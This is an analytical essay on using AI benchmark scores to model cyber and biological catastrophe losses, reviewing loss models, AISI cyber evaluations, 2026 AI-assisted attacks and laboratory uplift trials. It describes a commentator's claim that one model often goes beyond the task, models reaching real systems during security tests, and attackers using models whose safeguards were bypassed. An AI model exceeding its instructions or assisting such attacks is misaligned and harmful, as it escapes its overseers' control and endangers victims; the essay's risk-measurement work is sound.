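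A gap in work scores between two models with the same index score is evidence that the index is inefficient. To show that it is also insufficient, an analyst would have to find a characteristic that differs between the two models and check that it predicts other models' work scores. The earlier pair weakens the case for software engineering skill, an obvious candidate, because GPT-6 Astra trailed Fable 5.1 on that part of the index but tied with it on work score.

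Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and often goes beyond the task. This is one commentator's judgment, but it would explain why a model could do better on benchmarks than in office work. It would also make scores on work tasks a poor proxy for harm, because a model that exceeds its instructions might be less useful and more dangerous.

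The ranking also changes with the kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance.

AI models can also score well on realistic tasks without having much effect on the economy. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, one of the four benchmarks that Zhu held out, while AI's economic effects remained muted. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model it tested, Fable 5, produced acceptable work on 15.8 percent of real freelance projects.

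Hong and colleagues suggest this may be because someone still has to fix work that meets 65 percent of the checklist. Harm may have similar thresholds. A system that gets most steps of an attack right may cause no loss, while a slightly more capable system may complete the attack. If so, a straight line relating losses to the index would be the wrong damage model, however good the index was.

### From an index to a hazard curve

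The best argument for a capability index is hazard computability. Ho and colleagues can place any model on their scale once it has results on four of the benchmarks, and scores have risen steadily, which gives analysts a starting point for forecasting next year's. Few other AI measures cover as many models over as many years. But a hazard curve for AI would require the yearly rate of potentially harmful events involving systems above each score. That rate depends on how many people use each system and what they do with it, which the index doesn't measure.

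An index also ranks models consistently. Zhu cites a related study of AI prices that removed benchmarks flagged because their questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders, but the price index calculated from the scores moved by 0.49 log points a year. A catastrophe model has the same vulnerability because its damage function depends on the distances between scores as well as their order.

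Those distances can change. Lee gives Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart give it 166, probably because Epoch AI keeps adding results and estimates all the scores together. New data about other models can therefore change the score of an unchanged model. By contrast, new earthquakes do not alter the peak acceleration an instrument recorded last year. An insurer could keep one edition of the index for the life of a contract, but would then need a way to score new models on that edition.

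The scale is least certain near the top, where an insurer might expect the worst losses. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because so few models do well on them. Developers can also train a model for the benchmarks, which Hong and colleagues compare to preparing a high school student for the SAT. This would raise the model's score without necessarily making it better at other tasks.

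### Whether a specific score adds anything

An insurer that already has a general index may wonder whether to pay for a more specific test. Psychologists use the term incremental validity for how much a new score improves prediction when added to the scores already available. Measuring it is close to testing whether the general score is sufficient.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested this for common sense. They ran 23 models from six families on four well-known commonsense benchmarks and revised versions of them, then on eight other tasks that should require common sense, such as recognizing sarcasm or a character's false beliefs. They measured general ability with three benchmarks of grammar, mathematics and science.

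Many of the commonsense scores correlated with performance on the tasks. Once Gevers and Daelemans controlled for a model's size, family and general ability, no correlation remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The specific scores may still be useful, because with so many controls and only 23 models, a remaining correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be significant at the usual threshold even without that correction.

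Gevers and Daelemans also fitted a prediction formula to five model families and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each family. The specific scores helped with some tasks in this test. For questions about false beliefs, size and general ability alone gave an R² of −0.28, which is worse than always guessing the average. Adding commonsense scores raised it to 0.48. For judging whether stories were physically plausible, R² rose from 0.04 to 0.45. No version of the formula could predict how well models would recognize sarcasm.

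The two analyses may disagree because controlling for family removes the differences between families, which the formula has to predict for an unfamiliar family. A high commonsense score might only indicate that a developer trained its models well. The score would still help an insurer assess a new company's model, but its usefulness would not be evidence that the benchmark measures common sense in particular.

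All the models had between 1 and 72 billion parameters, and they chose from fixed answers instead of acting with tools, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems. They still suggest caution about choosing a cyber or biology score because its name matches the expected harm. Gevers and Daelemans grouped the benchmarks and tasks by subject, such as social or physical reasoning, and found that benchmark scores correlated less strongly with tasks in the same group than with tasks in other groups. Correcting flawed benchmark questions didn't reliably strengthen the correlations. One revised benchmark had a correlation of 0.35 with performance on the false-belief questions, compared with 0.88 for the original.

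## Cyber benchmark scores in a model of attack losses

Cybersecurity is the field where researchers have come closest to connecting AI test scores with dollar losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization SaferAI and several partners, estimates the annual losses attackers would cause if they had AI systems with particular scores on two hacking benchmarks. The scores serve as an intensity measure, though the paper doesn't use that term. The effects of AI in the model are expert estimates because no records link benchmark scores to losses. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

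### From a score to a yearly loss

Murray and colleagues built nine scenarios, each defined by a type of attacker, target and attack. The least skilled attackers are amateurs who trick small companies into paying false invoices, and the most skilled are state agencies that steal weapons designs. The other scenarios cover data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, the flooding of websites with traffic, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electric utilities.

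The expected yearly loss in each scenario is the product of four factors:

L = N × A × P × D

N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a successful attempt. For ransomware against small companies, Murray and colleagues estimated that without useful AI, 10 groups would each make 200 attempts a year. About 6.4 percent of the attempts would succeed, and each success would cost the victim about $0.8 million, for a total of $102 million a year.

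Murray and colleagues then used two benchmarks to estimate how AI would change each factor. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and a task's difficulty is usually judged by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench is built from real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. They used its hardest version, in which the AI system has to find the flaw. They used BountyBench for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the early steps of an attack within the success factor, and Cybench for the later steps and the damage.

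Experts estimate the link between a score and a factor. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain that each expert imagines an AI system that can reliably solve a certain benchmark task but nothing harder. The expert then estimates the factor for attackers who have full use of that system, and gives a lowest and highest plausible value. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for the small-company ransomware scenario. They made estimates for five tasks from each benchmark, discussed their estimates in an online workshop and then revised them.

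This took so much time that Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the questions in five roles, including network defense specialist and malware analyst. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, the computer picks an expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's range and multiplies the values. The table shows the results of 100,000 draws for small-company ransomware, using the simulated experts. Each cell gives the most likely value, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in parentheses.

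| Factor | Benchmark | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | BountyBench | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per attacker per year | BountyBench | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | Both | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Recovery cost per success | Cybench | $0.70 million ($0.28 million to $1.84 million) | $0.76 million ($0.38 million to $1.53 million) |
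| Total yearly loss | Both | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The $103 million in the last row is the peak of a lopsided distribution, while the $102 million for attacks without AI comes from multiplying single best estimates, so the similarity of the two figures doesn't mean that AI had no effect. When Murray and colleagues compared averages, the best AI of 2025 raised losses in seven of the nine scenarios.

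The two exceptions were ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. One reason is that the simulated experts thought AI tools of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other comes from the way the model handles uncertainty. Murray and colleagues represent each estimate of a quantity by a curve with an average of

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

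In an invented example, an expert estimates that the most likely number of attackers is 10, with limits of 5 and 60, and the average is 17.5. If the expert keeps the 10 but lowers the upper limit to 20, the average falls to 10.8. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than Murray and colleagues had used for attacks without AI, so the predicted loss could fall even where the most likely value had not changed.

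The model also uses its intensity measure differently from an earthquake model, in which intensity predicts only the damage. Here, the scores affect the number of attackers and attempts as well as the damage. Every attacker in a scenario has an equally capable AI system, so the result is the expected loss if that level of AI is available to all of them. Murray and colleagues note that an analyst could instead enter a range of scores to represent attackers with different AI systems. That would be a first step toward a hazard curve.

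### Five rules for choosing a benchmark

Murray and colleagues considered more than 20 cyber benchmarks and chose among them using five criteria. A benchmark should be unsaturated, meaning that the best AI systems still score well below the maximum. Researchers should accept it as credible, and its scoring should be fixed, without an AI judge. Its tasks should be relevant to the attack, and it should be possible to rank them by difficulty.

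The list of rules includes neither efficiency (how much losses vary among attacks made with equally capable systems) nor sufficiency (whether anything else about the attack would improve the prediction). The omission is understandable because both tests need a response to predict, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no verifiable data connect benchmark scores to changes in the factors.

Some of the rules still help with the tests indirectly. A benchmark must be unsaturated to be efficient, because if every AI system gets full marks, the score can't account for any of the differences in losses. Fixed scoring prevents an unchanged model's score from moving, as it can in Epoch AI's index. Credibility is less informative, because Murray and colleagues judge it by signs such as citations and appearances on well-known leaderboards, which partly measure popularity.

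Relevance is closest to the purpose of the tests, since a benchmark that requires the same skills as an attack seems more likely to predict the attack's success. But Murray and colleagues judge relevance by comparing a benchmark's tasks with the steps of the attack, and Gevers and Daelemans's results suggest that this kind of resemblance can be a poor guide.

The ranking rule keeps the experts' work manageable, but it discards information. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so Murray and colleagues ranked 47 of its tasks from easiest to hardest with the help of an AI model. The best system they knew of had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. To turn this into a single level, they added these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from rank 1, whose ranks total no more than 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 total 105, so they treated the system as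 able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

The experts were therefore estimating the effects of a system quite unlike the real one. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect and note that AI systems don't all solve tasks in the same order. Some of the human experts also thought that solving one task might indicate more help with breaking in than solving harder ones, because it was more like the real work. If they are right, the hardest task solved isn't a sufficient summary even of the benchmark it comes from.

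One of the study's results bears on practicality, which is the slope of the response. The experts' estimates rose more steeply from the easiest task to the hardest on BountyBench than on Cybench. BountyBench may be more relevant to attacks, or the five BountyBench tasks may cover a wider range of difficulty, in which case the steeper slope comes only from the scale.

The first rule also has to be rechecked with each generation of AI. GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of Cybench in 2024, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent of the 37 tasks its developer ran. The loss model's best BountyBench result was only 12.5 percent, but it came from an older system because the public leaderboard had no results for newer ones.

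AI models have since become much better at similar tests. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level hacking tasks run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Cybench probably no longer separates the strongest systems well. Once systems reach the top of a benchmark, the loss model assigns them all the same loss.

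### Disagreement among experts

Without records of losses, the closest substitute for residual scatter is the spread of the experts' estimates. The nine human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder.

Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the experts may be less sure what a very capable AI system would do in the real world. The other is that a probability can't go above 1, which limits how far apart estimates can be. The choice of units may also contribute. If estimates for a harder task are twice as large and the experts still differ by the same percentage, the variance is four times as large. β would not change, because engineers measure it in logarithms. Units can't be the whole explanation, because the distribution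 of total losses based on the human experts' estimates also developed heavier tails at higher capability, even after Murray and colleagues adjusted for its width.

The smaller spread for probabilities is also misleading because an attack has several steps that must all succeed. Modest uncertainty about the probability of each step therefore becomes large uncertainty about the probability that the whole attack succeeds. In the simulated experts' estimates for 2025, the 95th percentile for the probability of gaining entry to a company's systems is about five times the 5th. For the probability that the whole attack succeeds, the ratio is 34, compared with 16 for the number of attackers, 8 for the number of attempts and 7 for the recovery cost.

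The 95th percentile of the total yearly loss is about 200 times the 5th. If the natural logarithms of the loss follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is 1.6, compared with a β of 0.37 for the Van Nuys hotel with peak ground acceleration. Going from the best AI of 2025 to a system that solves the hardest tasks multiplies the most likely loss by only 1.9, which adds 0.64 to its natural logarithm. If the spread of estimates were a fair substitute for scatter, the scores would be very inefficient.

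It isn't a fair substitute, however, because uncertainty about an average is different from variation around it. Let s be the benchmark scores and θ the true values of the four factors, which nobody knows. The variance of the logarithm of the yearly loss, L, is then

Var(ln L | s) = E[Var(ln L | s, θ)] + Var(E[ln L | s, θ])

The first term on the right, which corresponds to β², is the scatter in outcomes that would remain if the factors were known. The second comes from not knowing the factors. Murray and colleagues state that all the randomness in their simulation reflects uncertainty about the parameters, not variation in outcomes. The model therefore estimates only the second term.

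The two terms can differ greatly in size. Suppose every expert agreed on the figures for ransomware without AI, so that the second term was zero. The 2,000 attempts would lead to 128 successes in an average year. If the attempts were independent, that number would typically vary by about 11, or less than 10 percent, which is tiny compared with a 200-fold range. But the loss from a single attempt would vary widely. About 94 percent of attempts would cost their targets nothing, and the rest would cost around $800,000 each. Agreement among experts would not reduce that variation. The yearly total would vary much more if many attacks relied on the same software flaw, because they would tend to succeed or fail together.

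An insurer could easily misread the table's $1.7 billion figure for the same reason. It means that the simulated experts' estimates imply a 5 percent chance that the average yearly loss is at least that high, not that a loss of that size should be expected in one year out of 20. The 1-in-100 and 1-in-250 year losses that insurers need depend on how much losses vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, very expensive attacks probably need a separate model.

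Agreement among experts doesn't make their estimates right, either. The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did, which would make the scores look more efficient. But all five were the same AI model in different roles, so they probably shared many errors. Their probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were as much as 70 percent lower. When Murray and colleagues ran both sets of estimates through the loss model, the human estimates produced much larger increases in losses, in some cases more than ten times as large.

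### Skills and access that the scores leave out

Murray and colleagues write that they would have liked to map AI capabilities directly to risk, but that the connection is too complex. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), from the same group, add in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability-based analyses often miss the attacker's behavior, the nature of the target and the path to harm.

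Persuasion is the clearest gap. Neither benchmark tests whether an AI system can deceive people, which Murray and colleagues list as a limitation of their work. Yet the study predicted that the AI of 2025 would raise losses the most in the scenario with amateurs and false invoices. The simulated experts attributed this increase to AI's ability to write convincing personal emails and gather information about the recipients, skills that the benchmark scores don't measure.

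The match is also loose for ransom payments. Murray and colleagues use Cybench here because some of its tasks involve cryptography, and better encryption might put more pressure on the victim, but they say the size of the payment probably has little to do with either benchmark. The simulated experts agreed, and thought payments depend mostly on the victim's finances, insurance and backups. These factors describe the victim rather than the attack, and a catastrophe model can account for them in its damage functions, as it does for building type. One damage function would therefore not fit every company, but these factors don't make the scores insufficient.

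A hacking score could still predict persuasion if the two skills always improved together. The human experts in the workshop discussed whether this link was weakening. Earlier AI systems that were good at programming were usually good at negotiating too, because both skills came from the same broad training on text. Newer training methods can improve technical skills without improving writing as much. Experts who rely on what they learned from older systems may therefore misjudge the persuasion skill of a newer system with the same hacking score.

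Access is missing for a different reason. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can fully use an AI system's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they have modified a model that anyone can download. Systems with the same scores therefore count as equally dangerous, however well their developers protect them. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the loss by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but they left this factor out because determined attackers could still get past most safeguards at the time.

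The model also leaves out changes in defense. If companies use AI to fix flaws faster, the same score will correspond to smaller losses next year than this year.

### The same model with a larger computing budget

Of the omitted characteristics, computing budget has the best evidence, because researchers can change it while keeping the AI model the same. They usually measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Most tests limit the budget to keep costs down. The limit didn't matter much with older models, which tended to get stuck early.

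AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the token limit now affects the result. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models from November 2025 and earlier much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's tests. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. The larger budget is about 4.6 doublings of the smaller, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. A test with the smaller budget would make the model look nearly harmless.

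A score from a test with a small budget is therefore not sufficient on AISI's tasks, although the outcome there is whether a model solves a task, not the loss from an attack. Adding the same correction to every score would not fix this, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. Two models with equal scores on a small budget could differ considerably on a large one. An analyst could instead pair the score with the budget, as Jalayer and colleagues paired peak ground acceleration with magnitude.

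Real attackers would have little reason to stop early. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60, which is trivial compared with a ransom of several hundred thousand dollars. In the loss model, Murray and colleagues don't ask the experts to assume any particular budget. The scores they use were also measured under different test conditions. The BountyBench test allowed three tries at each task, so they say its result slightly overstates what the system could do.

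The effect may be smaller in other fields. AISI cites results from the evaluation group METR which suggest that extra tokens stop helping on some software engineering tasks. AISI also can't say exactly how much of the gain comes from the AI models rather than the software that let them keep track of long attempts.

AISI found the same pattern in a more realistic test, a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over and would occupy a human expert for an estimated 20 hours. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, so its average is a minimum for what it can do.

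These attempts also show how much outcomes vary, which the expert estimates can't. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 attempts, although the model, the network and the maximum budget were the same each time. No benchmark score could have predicted which three would succeed, because the score was the same for all ten. If only a complete takeover causes a loss, that variation alone limits how efficient any score can be. Ten attempts are too few to measure the variation well, since the 95 percent interval for the success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent.

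The network had no active defenders, and the test didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network, but that the results don't show whether it could attack well-defended ones. An analyst who has the score would therefore also need to know how good the defenses are.

### The rise in attacks since September 2026

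Events in 2026 give a rough check on whether losses rise with the best available scores. Mythos Preview appeared in April. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform cyberattacks within months. Software companies were soon fixing flaws at record rates, but on September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared.

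The gap was still there in early November. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* that experts had not yet seen a matching increase in attackers' use of such flaws. A count of discovered flaws would therefore be a poor intensity measure by itself. AI helps defenders find and fix flaws and helps attackers use them, so the count can rise sharply while the damage does not.

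Three weeks later, in a blog post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC described a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. The two statements may be about different things, since an attack can use AI without using a newly discovered flaw, and victims' reports take time to arrive. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency attributes the rise largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise have lacked, but the attacks were faster, cheaper, more persistent and more numerous.

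This is hard to fit into a model based on the hardest task an AI system can solve. If attackers are succeeding against familiar weaknesses, their results may depend more on the price of an attempt than on how hard a task the AI can solve. Incidents during AI companies' own security evaluations suggest the same. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during these tests, and Martin reports that most of them got in using basic methods.

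The NCSC's account also bears on how the loss model divides the increase among its factors. The simulated experts did not estimate the number of attempts per attacker to be the main reason for higher losses in any of the nine scenarios. They expected attackers to limit their attempts because more attempts raise the risk of being caught and require more equipment. The agency's emphasis on speed, scale and persistence suggests that they may have underestimated this factor. But the increase could also come from new attackers rather than more attempts by existing ones, and the agency's description doesn't separate the two.

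Benchmark scores could still be useful if analysts scored the right system. Murray and colleagues use the best results they could find, which describe the strongest AI in existence. The autumn attacks suggest that the score of the best cheap model without effective safeguards might predict losses better.

The next few months may help show which score matters more. On December 1, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network AISI has built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. If losses follow the strongest systems, they should start to rise soon after this result, but if they follow cheap open models, the rise should come later, when those models can do the same.

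## Biology benchmark scores and laboratory trials

Experts had to estimate how much an AI model with a given score would help with cyberattacks. In biology, researchers have measured the help by giving some people AI models and others only the internet, then comparing how well the two groups do. They call the difference uplift.

AI models already score very well on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. In early 2025, according to a post published by METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Two trials published in February 2026 used models of about that generation. One found a large gain on written tasks, and the other found little or no gain in a physical laboratory.

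### Novices on written tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems from eight benchmarks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. All participants could search the internet. Those in the AI condition could also use several models, including o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and compare the models' answers.

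Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy. They answered short questions and alternated between working with and without AI, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. They worked on the long coding and design tasks, and each typically did one task, either with or without AI.

Access to AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so accuracy rose by a slightly smaller factor, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the average score rose from 5 to 28 percent, above the 22 percent that experts scored without AI, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

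The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49 percent and novices using them scored 25 percent. So even on written tasks, much of the model ability that the benchmark measures did not show up in users' answers.

Assisted novices did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was Long-Form Virology, a design task. Assisted novices averaged 53 percent on it and unassisted novices 58 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think AI didn't help here because they gave every participant the main scientific paper on the subject, so nobody needed AI to find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help with long tasks. It does show that uplift depends on the resources the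 comparison group has as well as on the model.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Shen Zhou Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), describes the laboratory trial. This is not the Hong who tested models on Epoch AI's work. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Both groups worked in the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

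The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together they stand in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though none involved a dangerous virus. The main outcome was success at cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, which Hong and colleagues call the core sequence. Participants had to work out the procedures themselves, without an instructor. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

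Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five without it (6.6 percent). If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 19 percent would succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

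The partial results look better for AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and in cell culture it succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. After seeing the results, they combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold. The 95 percent interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a modest harm and a large benefit.

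The results of an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory are even less certain. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to do a common three-day procedure. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favorable to AI would still occur by chance about one time in four. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the difference harder to interpret.

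| Trial | Response | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Correct answers on written tasks | About 5% | Just over 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | Core laboratory sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Hong and colleagues | Cell culture alone | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Whole procedure, first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

### Similar scores, different responses

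None of these trials measured efficiency, because that requires models with a range of scores and each trial amounts to one intensity level. The Los Alamos pilot used one model. The two larger trials offered several, but participants could switch freely between them, so no single score can be matched to each person's result.

The trials can still show how much outcomes vary between users at a single intensity level. In the laboratory trial, 4 people finished the core sequence and 73 with access to the same models did not. At Los Alamos, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished on their first attempt. A model's score can't explain differences between people who use the same model.

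The comparison between the two large trials is more useful because the models were very similar but the gains differed. The success rate rose about 3.5-fold in written tasks, while the pooled estimate for laboratory work is a 1.4-fold rise. The intervals overlap slightly, but the estimates are about 2.3 standard errors apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Part of the gap, though, comes from a ceiling on the ratio of success rates. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so even if everyone in the AI group had succeeded, their success rate would have been only 1.8 times as high. A ratio of odds has no such ceiling. AI multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by about 1.8, with an interval of roughly 0.9 to 3.5, which is still below the 4.16 for written tasks.

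The simplest reading is that biology scores predict how well people answer questions better than they predict how often people succeed in a laboratory. Ground-motion measures show the same pattern. In Burton's 19-story building, the measure that better predicted drift was the worse of the two at predicting floor acceleration. An insurer that wants to know how often people will succeed in a laboratory therefore can't rely on evidence about how well they answer questions.

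Two trials can't prove this, because they differed in more than the response. Most of the laboratory participants were undergraduates, half of them in biological fields, while none of those who answered the short written questions had a science background. Both trials also come from the same period. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, cites an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, nonsignificant gain on written tasks. The larger gain with 2025 models suggests that uplift on written work rises with the score, but the questions and participants also differed.

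### What held the novices back

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the small gain. One is that benchmarks leave out much of what laboratory work requires. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, and the questions don't test whether a person can handle equipment or judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because these skills are easier to learn by watching.

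The other explanation is that the novices didn't get everything they could from the models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and some hardly used the models. But those who used them more weren't significantly more successful at cell culture. Hong and colleagues say that both explanations may be true, and their trial can't distinguish between them.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations, adds a third possibility, that the advice was wrong. It examines the cloning task, which begins with a planning step that requires no laboratory skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed that step, but the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Only 12 of the 56 went on to succeed, and the original count had made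 it seem that the other 44 failed at the hands-on work.

This raises the apparent success rate of the hands-on step from 21 percent to 41 percent. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people with bad plans might have failed in the laboratory anyway. The 29 may also have been more careful than the rest, in which case 41 percent is too high for the whole group. Even so, many people failed at something a model could in principle have done for them. These models scored high on virology questions and still gave bad advice on a written part of the task, so hands-on skill was not the only thing the benchmark failed to measure.

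Hands-on skill may also matter less than people assume. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. The cell culture results partly support their argument. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be hard for people without a teacher, but 55 percent succeeded with only the internet. The very low completion rate for the core sequence is evidence against their argument.

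A benchmark that more closely resembles laboratory work might predict laboratory results better. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced one in November 2026, with 100 tasks that require a model to interpret raw data from routine experiments. Its questions would be more relevant, but its scores still wouldn't account for the user's skill, and nobody appears to have compared them with what people achieve in a laboratory.

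### User skill as an omitted characteristic

Hong and colleagues tested whether the benefit of AI depended on users' prior experience with biology or AI, their nonverbal reasoning, or the number of YouTube searches they made, and found no significant effect for any of these. These results do not establish that user skill doesn't matter or that a model's score could be sufficient without it.

Testing whether skilled people gain more from AI than unskilled people do does not show whether a benchmark score is sufficient. Sufficiency requires that skill make no difference to the outcome once the score is known. If skilled people outperform unskilled people by the same amount with or without AI, both groups gain equally from AI, but skill still affects the outcome, so the score is insufficient.

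The trial has some evidence of this. In the internet group, people with higher nonverbal reasoning scores did better at cell culture, with an odds ratio of 1.95. The odds ratio in the AI group was almost the same, at 1.84, though its interval of 0.94 to 3.62 just includes 1, which would mean no effect. Combining the two groups gives about 1.9, with an interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.9. So aptitude probably still helped to predict success among people with access to the same models.

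The evidence on experience is weaker. Hong and colleagues could run these tests only on cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. They had also excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, so the trial couldn't show how a trained biologist would compare with a beginner. The written trial doesn't allow that comparison either, because its two groups of participants worked on different tasks.

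The interface may matter too. In early sessions at Los Alamos, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with audio and video. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button, and they found the interface distracting. Switching to a text-based reasoning model seemed to solve the problem, although some users then complained that the answers were too long. Both the model and the interface changed, so it is unclear which change helped.

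### From laboratory success to an outbreak

Even a perfect prediction of laboratory success would not predict harm, because the trials don't measure how many people would try or how much damage each success would do. They measure something close to the chance that an attempt succeeds, which was only one of the four factors in the cyber loss model.

The only figures for this last link are forecasts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was about 0.3 percent if 5 percent of novices with AI could complete the core sequence, 0.7 percent if 25 percent could, and 1.3 percent if half could.

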